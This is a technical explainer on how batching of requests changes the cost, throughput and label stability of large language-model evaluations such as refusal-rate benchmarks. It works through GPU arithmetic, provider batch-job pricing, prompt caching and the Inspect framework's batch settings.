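# How batching affects the cost and reliability of large-scale model evaluations

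## What batching means when a model is evaluated

Batching means processing requests to a language model in groups instead of one at a time. It matters for evaluations because they are large. Suppose a laboratory wants to measure a model's refusal rate, the share of prompts it declines to answer, on 10,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Sending the prompts one at a time and waiting for each reply would be slow and would leave expensive hardware mostly idle, so the laboratory, or the company that runs the model for it, processes them in groups. This raises the questions of what batching saves and whether the same model would have a different refusal rate if the same prompts were grouped differently.

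### From prompt to score

Each of the 10,000 test cases is an item, meaning a prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer. For example, a harmless item might use the prompt "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" The evaluation software sends the prompt to the model, which generates instructions or, if its safety training makes it react to the word "kill", a refusal. The software then has to turn that text into a label.

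When there are thousands of free-form answers to label, evaluators often leave the labelling to a second model, the grader. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a simple grader that receives a prompt and response and returns "yes" if the response is a refusal. It also includes a finer grader that scores each response from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown that blocks even safe neighbouring requests). A hedged answer that leaves out key details gets a 2 on that scale, but a yes-or-no grader has to label it as either a refusal or not a refusal. A small change of wording can most easily change the label on borderline answers like this one.

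Scoring rules can also let one message decide the result of a whole run. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that use tools. Its grader reads each of the model's messages, and the run counts as a refusal if the grader answers "yes" for any of them.

Last comes the score. On a mixed set a refusal is right for a harmful prompt and wrong for a harmless one, so some benchmarks count errors instead of refusals. XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. The error rate that *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) gives for it is

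wrong rate = (250/450) × (share of harmless prompts refused, fully or partly) + (200/450) × (share of harmful prompts fully answered).

The weights cancel the denominators, and what remains is the number of wrong decisions divided by 450.

An item graded by a model therefore requires at least two requests, one to the model under test and one to the grader. The laboratory's 10,000 items require at least 20,000 requests. Both kinds of request can run in batches, so how they are grouped could in principle affect a label at either step.

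### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because each token depends on everything before it, one different word early in an answer can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.

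The work has two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known at the start, so the GPU (the processor that does the model's arithmetic) can handle them in parallel. During decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, with one pass through the model for each. These passes cannot run in parallel because each depends on the token from the previous one. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the open-source server program vLLM, points out that decoding leaves most of the GPU's computing power unused and accounts for most of the time a single request takes.

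To write a new token, the model needs vectors called attention keys and values for every earlier token in the sequence. The server stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache takes up a lot of memory. Kwon and colleagues put it at 800 KB per token for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, or up to 1.6 GB for one request of 2,048 tokens.

The token the model writes depends on how it is chosen from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 51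 percent and the first token of a helpful answer has 49 percent. Greedy decoding picks the refusal every time, whereas sampling at temperature 1 picks it in about half of the runs. Greedy decoding should therefore make an evaluation repeatable, but only if the computed probabilities stay the same, and small rounding differences between batches can change which of two such close tokens is more probable.

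Evaluators cannot always choose greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026 warn that setting the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, and Anthropic had already blocked non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. UK AISI's *Model Providers* says that Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), no longer passes the setting to Anthropic's models. Evaluators can choose greedy decoding when they run an open model on their laboratory's own machines, but in Inspect they must turn sampling off, because its interface to Hugging Face's transformers library samples by default.

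### Why servers group requests, and how

During decoding, a server that handles one request at a time has to read the entire model from memory to produce each token. If 30 requests are decoded together, one read can serve all of them. *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating model servers, gives this as the reason throughput rises with batch size until computation becomes the bottleneck.

In static batching, the older method, the server collects some requests, pads them to equal length, and keeps the group together until the longest answer is complete. If four answers need 20, 50, 80 and 400 tokens, the batch runs for 400 steps, and only one request is still generating tokens during the last 320. New requests wait until the whole batch finishes.

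Continuous batching removes the wait by letting finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join it after every step. A new request therefore takes over the first slot after step 20 instead of step 400. The serving system Orca introduced the technique in 2022, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes it as the standard in modern serving systems.

Because of this flexibility, the number of requests in a batch, the number of tokens, the mix of lengths and each request's position can all change from one step to the next, as *CoRun* (2026) notes. Servers may also split a long prompt into pieces and process them alongside other requests' decoding. An item with a 400-token answer can therefore be processed at up to 400 batch sizes, depending on which other requests are running at each step.

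### Three practices under one name

So far, "batch" has meant an inference batch, the set of requests that a server processes together in one pass through the model. Evaluators also use the word for batch jobs and multi-item prompts, so a claim that "batching changes the results" is hard to assess without knowing which of the three it concerns.

How much control an evaluator has over the inference batch depends on where the model runs. Through Inspect's Hugging Face interface, the evaluator sets an upper limit, 32 requests by default, and the software runs a smaller batch if no new request arrives for two seconds. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server, form the batches themselves, and the evaluator can only limit how many requests are open at once, again 32 by default. On a hosted service the evaluator has little influence, because its requests share the servers with other customers'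 requests. Thinking Machines stress that the batch size depends on the server's load, which is effectively random from the user's side. The inference batch affects the operator's cost per request but not the text the model reads. It can also affect the arithmetic, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

A batch job is a file of requests that the evaluator sends to a provider for later processing, usually at a lower price. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists large-scale evaluations among the uses of batch jobs. One job may hold up to 100,000 requests or 256 MB, whichever limit it reaches first. Each request carries an identifier so that the evaluator can match its result to the right item. Anthropic handles each request independently, so no request's text enters another's. The provider's servers still decide which requests to compute together,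 so requests may share a GPU, and a job of 10,000 requests need not become an inference batch of 10,000. A single batch of that size is implausible for a large model because of the memory that KV caches need.

Evaluation software can hide most of this from the evaluator. UK AISI's *Batch Mode* describes an option in Inspect that queues requests, sends them in jobs of 100 by default, checks for results and returns each one to its item. At that setting, the laboratory's 10,000 prompts would make about 100 jobs, and the grading requests about 100 more. UK AISI considers batch jobs a good fit for question-and-answer evaluations graded by a model. They are a bad fit for tasks in which a model takes many steps in turn, because every step has to wait for another job to come back. The evaluator decides whether to use batch jobs. Using them changes the price and the waiting time, and may also change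 the arithmetic, depending on how the provider runs the jobs.

With a multi-item prompt, by contrast, the evaluator writes several test items into one prompt and asks the model to answer them together. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) proposed this method to save money. Its prompt first shows some worked examples in the same grouped format, then lists the new questions with the labels Q[1], Q[2] and so on. The model labels its answers A[1], A[2] and so on, so that a program can separate them. With b items in each prompt, N items need N/b requests instead of N, and the items in a prompt share the cost of the instructions and examples. At five items per prompt, the laboratory would send 2,000 prompts instead of 10,000.

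Putting several questions in one prompt changes the text the model receives. A question about a frozen Python process might appear next to a request for help with a burglary, and the model reads both before it answers either. Each could affect the answer to the other because they share a prompt, even without rounding differences. Scoring also becomes harder. If the model refuses a five-question prompt in one sentence, the evaluators have to decide whether to count one refusal or five.

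The three practices can occur together. An evaluator may put five items into each prompt and send the prompts as a batch job. The server then groups the requests into inference batches without the evaluator's input. "Batch size" could then mean the number of items in a prompt, requests in a job, or requests in an inference batch. Without qualification, it means the last of these.

### Flips, noise and bias

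Suppose the laboratory's first run labels 4,000 of the 10,000 answers as refusals, a rate of 40.0 percent. The laboratory runs the evaluation again, changing only the batch size, and ten items get a different label. Each of these is a flip, which is a change in an item's score or label when only the running condition has changed.

The effect of the ten flips on the refusal rate depends on their direction. If five go from refusal to answer and five from answer to refusal, the count is still 4,000 and the rate stays at 40 percent. If all ten go from refusal to answer, the count falls to 3,990 and the rate to 39.9 percent. Answers can therefore change without changing the score, and the number of flips alone is not enough to work out how far the score has moved.

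Noise averages out over repeated runs, whereas bias shifts the average score in one direction however many times the evaluation is repeated. A single pair of runs can be a poor guide to which is present, because noise seldom splits evenly between the two directions. If ten labels flip between two runs, and each is equally likely to flip either way, independently of the others, a five-five split occurs only about a quarter of the time (252 cases in 1,024). All ten would flip the same way in 2 cases in 1,024, so that result would be fair evidence of bias. When outputs are sampled, some labels will change between two runs even if the batches are identical, and a comparison has to separate those changes from any effect of batching.

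Flips also affect scores more on a small test set. Ten flips in one direction move a score over 10,000 items by 0.1 percentage points, but they move a score over XSTest's 450 prompts by 2.2. When a test set mixes harmful and harmless prompts, the refusal rate can stay the same while the model's responses get worse. If five harmful prompts flip from refusal to full answer and five harmless ones flip from answer to refusal, the refusal rate doesn't change, but all ten flips are new errors, so the share of wrong responses on XSTest rises by 2.2 points.

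## The arithmetic of cost per item as the batch grows

An evaluator could avoid most batch effects by running every request alone. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that this would make a server's output deterministic but severely reduce its throughput. Two hardware speeds and the size of the model are enough to roughly estimate the reduction.

### The time of one decoding step

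In each decoding step the GPU reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, plus the KV cache of each request. The arithmetic comes to about two operations per parameter for each request, one multiplication and one addition. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the step takes as long as the slower of them:

t(B) = max[ (weight bytes + B × cache bytes per request) / memory bandwidth, B × 2 × parameters / arithmetic rate ]

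The step generates one token for each of the B requests, so each token uses t(B)/B seconds of GPU time. Multiplying this by the rental price per second gives the cost per token.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives this formula for short texts, where the cache is small enough to ignore, and then adds the cache for longer ones. In the short-text version, reading and arithmetic take equally long at a critical batch size:

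B* = bytes per parameter × arithmetic rate / (2 × memory bandwidth)

Until the batch size reaches B*, adding a request doesn't lengthen the step, so the cost per token falls as 1/B. Beyond that point, each added request lengthens the step for the whole batch, and the cost per token stays constant.

### An 8-billion-parameter model on one H100

NVIDIA lists its H100 SXM GPU with 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers. The last figure applies only to weight matrices with zeros in a fixed half of their entries, which ordinary models don't have, and the GPU rental company Spheron labels it "w/ sparsity". The peak for ordinary weights is half that, about 989 teraFLOPS.

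At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 GB, which the GPU reads in 4.8 ms. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. The cache stores a key and a value for each head at two bytes per number, so each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131 KB. A sequence of 2,000 tokens therefore takes up 0.26 GB of cache, which the GPU reads in 0.08 ms. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 ms.

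| Batch size | Memory time per step | Arithmetic time per step | Time per token | GPU cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 ms | 0.02 ms | 4.9 ms | $14.29 |
| 8 | 5.4 ms | 0.13 ms | 0.68 ms | $1.99 |
| 32 | 7.3 ms | 0.52 ms | 0.23 ms | $0.67 |
| 64 | 9.8 ms | 1.0 ms | 0.15 ms | $0.45 |
| 128 | 14.8 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.12 ms | $0.34 |
| 240 | 23.6 ms | 3.9 ms | 0.10 ms | $0.29 |

The last column gives the cost of decoding 400 tokens per answer at $2.65 an hour, Spheron's on-demand list price on 17 November 2026. A different hourly price would change the cost in every row by the same factor.

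Nearly all of the saving comes while batches are still small. Going from one request to eight removes 86 percent of the cost, and by batch size 64 only 3 percent of the original cost is left. Going from 64 to 240 cuts the remaining cost by a third. That saves only 16 cents on this evaluation, but the same proportional saving would be noticeable to a laboratory that generates billions of tokens a week.

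The table stops at 240 because the memory is full. The weights leave 64 GB, enough for 244 sequences of this length. The real limit is a little lower because the software needs memory too. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that vLLM reserves 90 percent of the GPU's memory by default, which would leave room for about 213 sequences.

Arithmetic is never the limit in this example. B* works out at 295, more requests than fit. Even with unlimited memory, each extra request would add 0.08 ms of cache reading and only 0.016 ms of arithmetic, so reading would stay the slower of the two at any batch size. Only with sequences shorter than about 410 tokens could arithmetic catch up. The cost per token therefore has a floor of 0.08 ms, the time to read one request's own cache, which no other request can share. The cost is twice that floor when the caches together are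 as large as the weights:

B₂ = weight bytes / cache bytes per request = 16 / 0.26 ≈ 61

Increasing the batch size beyond B₂ can reduce the cost per item by less than a factor of two. B₂ is more useful to an evaluator than B* because it accounts for item length.

Concurrency settings can keep a run well below the memory limit. With Inspect's default of 32 open requests, this model would take 0.23 ms per token, 2.3 times as long as at 240.

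Batching also does little for prefill, because one prompt already keeps the GPU busy enough that adding others barely helps. If the sequences average 2,000 tokens while the model writes 400, the prompts are about 1,800 tokens long, and reading one takes about 29 ms at the GPU's peak arithmetic rate. Decoding the answer takes 1,940 ms at batch size 1 and 39 ms per item at batch size 240. Prefill thus grows from 1.5 percent of an item's cost to over 40 percent, and the cost of the whole item falls by a factor of 29, compared with 49 for decoding alone. Real prefill takes longer than 29 ms because matrix multiplications run below the peak rate. Gond and colleagues measured at most 527 teraFLOPS on the PCIe version of the H100, about 70 percent of that card's peak.

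Larger batches generally save less on graders than on the model under test. A grader that reads a prompt and an answer and then writes "yes" or "no" does nearly all its work in prefill, so a larger batch saves little. If the grader reasons at length before its verdict, batching affects its cost as it would for any other long answer.

### Measured throughput

Real servers are slower than the formula's lower bound on time implies. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, on one H100 with vLLM. Throughput was 139.6 tokens per second at batch size 1, 947 at 8, 3,377 at 32 and 10,230 at 128. Continuous batching, with every request available at the start, reached 17,686. At an assumed $4 an hour, the cost per million output tokens fell from $7.96 at batch size 1 to $0.063 with continuous batching, a factor of 127.

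The shape of this curve is close to the estimate. Verma's costs had fallen by 85 percent at batch size 8 and by 96 percent at 32, against 86 and 95 percent in the table. But a lone request took 7.2 ms per token instead of the estimated 4.9, probably because the formula leaves out the time the CPU needs to prepare each step and start the GPU's kernels. The fastest run exceeded the formula's maximum of 10,200 tokens per second for 2,000-token sequences, presumably because Verma's answers stopped at 256 tokens and left much less cache to read.

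That cap makes the benchmark a poor guide to evaluation costs in one respect, because answers cut off at the same length finish together and fixed batches then waste few slots. When Verma ran the same model with the same cap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 59 percent of the answers hit the limit. Accuracy was 51.55 percent, compared with 93.18 percent when answers could run to 1,024 tokens, so the lower cap is unsuitable for evaluating the model.

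Large speed-ups in the literature often combine the effects of batching and better software. On 256 GSM8K problems, Verma got 24.1 tokens per second from Hugging Face's library with one request at a time, 653.5 with fixed batches of 32, and 13,392.5 from vLLM, which is 556 times the first figure. But if the two experiments are comparable, vLLM was already almost six times as fast as the library at batch size 1, and that part of the gain did not come from batching.

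*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a far smaller gain at batch size eight than the estimate, but its figures are hard to reconcile with its stated answer length of 256 tokens. LLaMA-2-13B on an A100, an older GPU, handled 1.4 requests per second one at a time, 2.8 in batches of eight and 14.1 with vLLM. A 13-billion-parameter model has 26 GB of 16-bit weights, and even an H100 would need about two seconds to read them 256 times, which is too slow for 1.4 requests per second. Either most answers were much shorter or the weights were compressed, so the result is weak evidence about the curve.

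Gond and colleagues provide a cleaner check on the steep part of the curve. Their server produced 845 tokens per second with 10 requests and 931 with 11. Both rates work out to 11.8 ms per step, so the eleventh request added no time.

Engineers have usually assumed that throughput levels off as the batch grows because the GPU runs out of arithmetic capacity. Recasens and colleagues tested this by tracing GPU activity on a 64 GB H100. The throughput of OPT-2.7B, a small open model, rose from 225 tokens per second at batch size 1 to 7,607 at 256, a 34-fold gain for 256 times as many requests. Execution time hardly changed up to batch size 32, then grew.

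The traces suggested that memory was the bottleneck. Attention, which reads the KV cache, did at most one operation per byte read, both at batch size 1 and at the largest batch. At the largest batch, it spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data. In the smaller OPT-1.3B, attention's share of each step grew from about 5 percent to over 40 percent as the batch grew, while matrix multiplication's share fell from about half to under 10 percent. The GPU also sat idle between steps while waiting for the CPU, for as much as 30 percent of the time at batch size 512.

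This supports the cache term in the formula, but the plateau probably comes earlier in these older models than in current ones, because OPT stores more cache per token. Kwon and colleagues gave a figure of 800 KB per token for the 13-billion-parameter version, six times the figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

Once throughput has levelled off, memory can be better used for a second copy of the model than for a bigger batch. OPT-1.3B reached 83 percent of its maximum throughput at batch size 96, using 16 percent of its cache space. Two copies on one GPU, each with batches of up to 256, produced a third more tokens than one copy with the largest batch, because one copy could compute while the other waited. Llama-2-13B ran out of memory at about 80 requests, before its throughput had levelled off, so it had no room for a second copy.

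The same bend appears at different batch sizes on other engines and GPUs. In *Bench360* (2025), doubling the batch from 16 to 32 on an L4, a much smaller GPU, raised throughput by 43 percent with vLLM and 62 percent with SGLang. Part of the early gain also comes from fixed overheads. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) finds that scheduling each request dominates at small and medium batch sizes.

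### Idle slots and padding

Static batches cost more per token than the formula suggests because many of their slots do no useful work. The batch described earlier, with answers of 20, 50, 80 and 400 tokens, occupies four slots for 400 steps. It produces 550 tokens in 1,600 slot-steps, so each token costs almost three times as much as it would if every slot were in use. Padding also wastes computation during prefill. If three prompts of 200 tokens share a static batch with one of 1,400, the GPU processes 5,600 positions to read 2,000 tokens.

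Larger static batches make this worse because they are more likely to include a straggler. Suppose that 99 percent of answers take 400 tokens and the rest get stuck in a loop until they reach a 4,000-token limit. The chance that a batch includes a looping answer is 8 percent at batch size 8, 47 percent at 64 and 91 percent at 240. Batches of these sizes then run for about 680, 2,110 and 3,680 steps on average. With the step times from the table held fixed, an item takes 0.46 seconds of GPU time at batch size 8, 0.32 at 64 and 0.36 at 240. Past a certain point, stragglers add more GPU time per item than the larger batch saves. Continuous batching would reduce the time per item at batch size 240 to 0.04 seconds.

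Orca, the first server with continuous batching, reserved memory for the longest answer a request might produce. If a server reserves room for 8,192 tokens per request and the average sequence uses 2,000, only 59 requests fit on the example GPU instead of 244, and each token takes 0.16 ms of GPU time instead of 0.10. vLLM's PagedAttention removed most of that waste by allocating cache memory in small blocks as the text grows. Evaluators are now most likely to encounter static batches and their padding in scripts that call a model library directly.

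Long answers also slow other requests only slightly under continuous batching. Verma sent 40 short requests alone and then together with eight 800-token ones, and the median short request slowed by 2 to 7 percent. The remaining inefficiency comes at the end of the run, when no new items are left to fill the slots. A single looping answer of 4,000 tokens can keep the GPU almost empty for some 20 seconds. Starting the longest items first shortens this period, if the evaluator can guess which they are.

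### The cost of a whole run

An evaluation of N items occupies the machine for

run time = F + N × c(B) + waiting

where F is the fixed time to get started and c(B) is the GPU time per item, including prefill. Waiting covers the time when the laboratory pays for a GPU that has too little to do. In the worked example c(B) is 1.97 seconds at batch size 1, 0.090 at 64 and 0.068 at 240.

Loading the model accounts for most of F. In Verma's timings for Qwen3-8B, a restart took 11 seconds when the machine still had the weights in its main memory. A first start took 139 seconds from local storage and 201 seconds from a shared network drive.

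The fixed cost equals the total cost of the items when N = F/c(B). With a cold start of 139 seconds, this is about 1,500 items at batch size 64 and about 70 at batch size 1, so start-up makes up a larger share of the cost when batching is more efficient. A laboratory that runs 50 benchmarks of 100 items each with batches of 64, and a cold start for each benchmark, pays for nearly two hours of loading and under eight minutes of evaluation. Keeping one server running for all 50 would save far more than any change of batch size. For a single benchmark of 10,000 items, c(B) determines most of the cost, because the items take 15 minutes at batch size 64 and over five hours at batch size 1.

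Sandboxes, the isolated environments in which a model under test can run code or use tools, add to both F and waiting time. Someone has to start each one and pay for the machine it runs on. Sandboxes can also limit B. If the laboratory can keep only 30 open, at most 30 items are in progress, and fewer are generating text because some are waiting for a command to finish. Graders also add waiting time when they run on a separate GPU and receive their work only after the model under test has finished everything.

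### Long reasoning traces

When models reason at length before answering, the cost per item flattens at a smaller batch size, because each request needs a larger cache. For the example model with an average of 32,000 tokens per sequence, each cache takes up 4.2 GB, so B₂ falls from 61 to about 4 and only 15 requests fit in memory. The time per token falls from 6.0 ms at batch size 1 to 1.6 ms at 15, so the full benefit of batching shrinks from a factor of 49 to less than 4.

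When an H100's memory is full, the GPU time per token is roughly the 24 ms it takes to read all 80 GB, divided by the number of requests that fit. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, whose weights take up 64 GB. At 8,000 tokens, each request needs about 2 GB of cache, so eight requests fit in the remaining 16 GB and each token takes 3 ms of GPU time. That is thirty times as long as in the 2,000-token example, for a model four times the size.

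Verma's figures for Qwen3-14B follow the same pattern. vLLM reported room for 245,088 tokens of cache on one H100. From that, Verma calculated that the cache could hold 119 sequences of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768, but did not test those counts under load. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) shows that measured throughput with vLLM also levels off sooner when inputs and outputs are longer.

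Some newer models need less cache. Qwen3.5-9B replaces full attention in many of its layers with a state that does not grow with the text. Under identical settings, its cache had room for 841,632 tokens, against 221,056 for Qwen3-8B. But it was slower at processing long prompts, by a factor of 2.7 to 5.2 in Verma's test.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. This pushes the flattening point the other way, towards larger batches. A lone request needs only its own experts' weights, but different requests choose different experts, so the amount the GPU has to read grows with the batch. If each token uses one expert in s and the choices are random, Erdil's formula for the share of expert weights read in a step is

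1 − (1 − 1/s)^B.

With s = 32, that share is 3 percent for one request, 64 percent for 32 requests and nearly 100 percent for 256. *XShare* (2026) reports a comparable rise, to 62 percent of all experts at batch size 32 and 95 percent at 64.

The early saving is therefore much smaller than for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Going from 1 request to 32 multiplies the expert weights read by 20, so the amount read per token falls by only about a third. Going from 32 to 256 cuts it by another factor of five. This model therefore gets very little of the benefit of batching at a batch size of 32, where the dense 8-billion-parameter model already gets most of it.

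Arithmetic also becomes the limit only at larger batch sizes, because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per expert as the batch size divided by s, which is 8 for a batch of 256 in this example. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) puts the batch size needed to make such models compute-bound in the thousands. Tokens are also spread unevenly, so some experts receive one or two while others receive many. *Sieve* (2026) finds that in Mixtral, an early model of this kind, almost no experts are limited by memory at batch sizes of 64 or more, whereas in recent models a large share are still limited by memory even in large batches.

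Fitting thousands of requests in memory is a separate problem, because all the experts have to stay there whether or not a given token uses them. Verma compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters per token, with the dense Qwen3-4B on one H100. The larger model produced 4,618 tokens per second and the smaller one 12,767, although they do similar amounts of arithmetic per token. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap is not purely due to the experts.

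Spreading a model over many GPUs makes room for more requests, but the GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. Erdil notes that this traffic grows in proportion to the batch, while the traffic from reading weights does not, so the cheapest batch size may be below B* when a provider also wants fast answers. A laboratory with a few hundred items in progress will struggle to fill such a system, but a provider that pools requests from many customers can do so more easily and can fill empty slots with non-urgent work.

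## What providers charge for batch jobs and what the discount costs in time

Evaluators who use a hosted model pay by the token, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half the standard price for batch jobs. That saving is much smaller than the factor of 29 in the worked example above because a request at the standard price already shares its GPU with other customers' requests. The standard price therefore presumably includes most of the benefit of batching, and customers get the discount mainly for agreeing to wait longer for results.

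### Current terms

The discount has stayed the same while the limit on job size has grown. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Message Batches API* (2024) announced the same 50 percent discount on jobs of up to 10,000 requests, a tenth of today's limit. Together AI's *Improved Batch Inference API* (2025) announced the same discount on most of the models the company hosts.

Providers differ more in how large a job can be and in what happens when a job exceeds its time limit. The terms below come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Batch API* and two Google services, whose terms are as of June 2026. Google's *Batch API* covers the Gemini API for developers, and Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini* covers its cloud platform.

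| Service | Largest job | Time window | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | 24 hours; most jobs finish within one | Finished results come back; the rest expire and cost nothing |
| OpenAI | 50,000 requests and 200 MB | 24 hours | Finished results come back at the batch price; OpenAI cancels the rest |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 GB input file | Target of 24 hours, expiry at 48 | No results come back |
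| Google Cloud | 200,000 requests; 1 GB input file | Up to 72 hours in the queue, then 24 hours of running | Google cancels the job and charges for finished requests only |

An OpenAI batch job can only contain requests to one model, so comparing three models takes at least three jobs. OpenAI doesn't sell a shorter completion window, according to its *Batch API FAQ*.

A batch job can finish sooner than ordinary requests. If each answer takes 16 seconds and the evaluator keeps 32 ordinary requests open at a time, the 10,000 answers take about 83 minutes, which is longer than most of Anthropic's batch jobs take. Anthropic and OpenAI also give batch jobs their own rate limits, which helps customers whose ordinary limits are low. However, the evaluator can't be sure when a batch job will finish, and the same job could take a day. Anthropic warns that high demand or a large volume of requests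 can slow processing and cause more requests to expire.

### A worked bill

Suppose each of the laboratory's 10,000 items has a 500-token prompt and an 800-token answer. The run then uses 5 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at a standard price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with both prices halved for batch jobs.

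| | Standard | Batch job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million input tokens | $20 | $10 |
| 8 million output tokens | $160 | $80 |
| Total | $180 | $90 |

Output accounts for 89 percent of the bill, so the length of the answers affects the cost far more than the length of the prompts. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the batch job would cost $810 and ordinary requests $1,620.

Grading adds to this cost, mostly through input tokens. If the grader takes in 1,500 tokens per item (the prompt, the answer and its own instructions) and outputs five, grading the whole run as a batch job would cost about $30 on Opus 5.5 and less than a dollar on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model. Using a cheaper grader saves much more than the batch discount, if it labels the answers well enough.

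### Prompt caching

Many evaluations open every prompt with the same text, such as instructions or worked examples. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed form of that text and reuses it when a later prompt starts the same way. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. When a later request reuses the stored text, which is called a hit, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for that text on most models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5.

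These factors multiply with the batch discount. A million cached tokens cost $0.10 in a batch job on Opus 5.5, compared with $4 for the same tokens at the standard price without caching.

The size of the saving depends on the hit rate. Suppose all 10,000 prompts begin with the same 4,000 tokens of instructions and examples. Without caching, this shared text adds $80 to the batch bill. With five-minute caching, a request that hits pays $0.0004 for the shared text and a request that misses pays $0.01, because it has to store the text again. If h is the share of requests that hit,

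cost of the shared text = $4 × h + $100 × (1 − h).

Anthropic reports that cache hit rates in batch jobs typically range from 30 to 98 percent. The shared text would cost $71 at the bottom of that range and $6 at the top. Caching would cost more than it saves if fewer than 21 percent of requests hit the cache. With one-hour caching, the break-even point rises to 51 percent, though the longer lifetime should also produce more hits.

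Cache hits are uncertain in batch jobs because they depend on timing. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text becomes available only when the first response begins. An evaluator who sends ordinary requests can wait for that moment before sending the rest. In a batch job, the provider runs requests concurrently and in any order, so hundreds may start before there is anything to reuse. The cache also expires if more than five minutes pass between requests. Anthropic lets customers fill the cache in advance with a request that generates no answer, but it doesn't accept such requests in batch jobs.

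Evaluators have to mark where the shared text ends. They can also lose the saving by putting the mark after the part that differs between items, because they then pay the storage price for every request and never get a cache hit. Openings below a minimum length aren't cached, and no error message appears. That minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens across the models that Anthropic lists. The token counts returned with each response show whether caching worked.

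Google doesn't apply its batch discount to cached input. On Google Cloud, a cached token costs a tenth of the standard price whether or not it is part of a batch job. The Gemini API also charges its standard caching rates for cache hits in batch jobs. A Google batch job therefore saves money only on output and uncached input.

### How Inspect forms batch jobs

Inspect's default of 100 requests per job is a target. According to UK AISI, if the queue fills slowly, Inspect waits at most 15 seconds and sends what it has. It then checks every 15 seconds whether the job has finished. It allows at most 50 unfinished jobs per provider at a time.

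At these settings, the laboratory can have at most 5,000 requests pending with the provider at once. If every job takes an hour, its 200 jobs for answers and grades take at least four hours. With 1,000 requests per job, there are 20 jobs and all the answers can run at once. The run then takes about two hours, one for the answers and one for the grades. Google Cloud also advises customers to submit one job of 200,000 requests rather than 1,000 jobs of 200.

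Jobs can stay small whatever the setting if few items are in progress. With only 30 sandboxes open, for example, a job will contain at most 30 requests unless items make several requests at once. Inspect ignores the batch setting for providers without a batch service that Inspect supports, so an evaluator who expects half price may pay the full price.

### Why agent tasks are a poor fit

A graded question-and-answer item needs only two batch jobs in sequence, but an agent task, in which the model uses tools over many turns, needs one for every turn. A 40-turn task would take 40 hours if each job took an hour, and 40 days if each took the full 24 hours.

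Waiting for whole jobs makes this worse, because an item can't start its next turn until the slowest request in its job is done. Suppose 99 percent of requests take ten minutes, 1 percent take an hour, and slow requests occur independently. If each result came back as soon as it was ready, 40 turns would take seven hours on average. But 63 percent of jobs with 100 requests include at least one slow request, so the average wait per turn is 42 minutes and the task takes 28 hours. With ten requests per job, the task would take about ten hours.

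Long waits can also make the discount backfire, because an agent sends its growing history to the model again at every turn. Consider a task whose first prompt has 1,000 tokens and whose history grows by 1,000 tokens per turn, half of them written by the model. Over 40 turns the model reads 820,000 tokens and writes 20,000. At Opus 5.5 prices, one such task costs:

| How the requests run | Input | Output | Total |
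|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, five-minute cache, history always found | $0.36 | $0.40 | $0.76 |
| Batch jobs, five-minute cache, history always expired | $2.05 | $0.20 | $2.25 |
| Batch jobs, one-hour cache, history always found | $0.24 | $0.20 | $0.44 |

Batch mode therefore triples the cost of this task if each turn waits more than five minutes and the cache expires. Inspect's default settings could cause this. According to UK AISI, Inspect turns on caching for Anthropic's models and switches an item to the one-hour cache when its requests are too far apart, but it doesn't make this switch in batch mode. An evaluator can select the one-hour cache by hand, which saves money if most jobs return within the hour.

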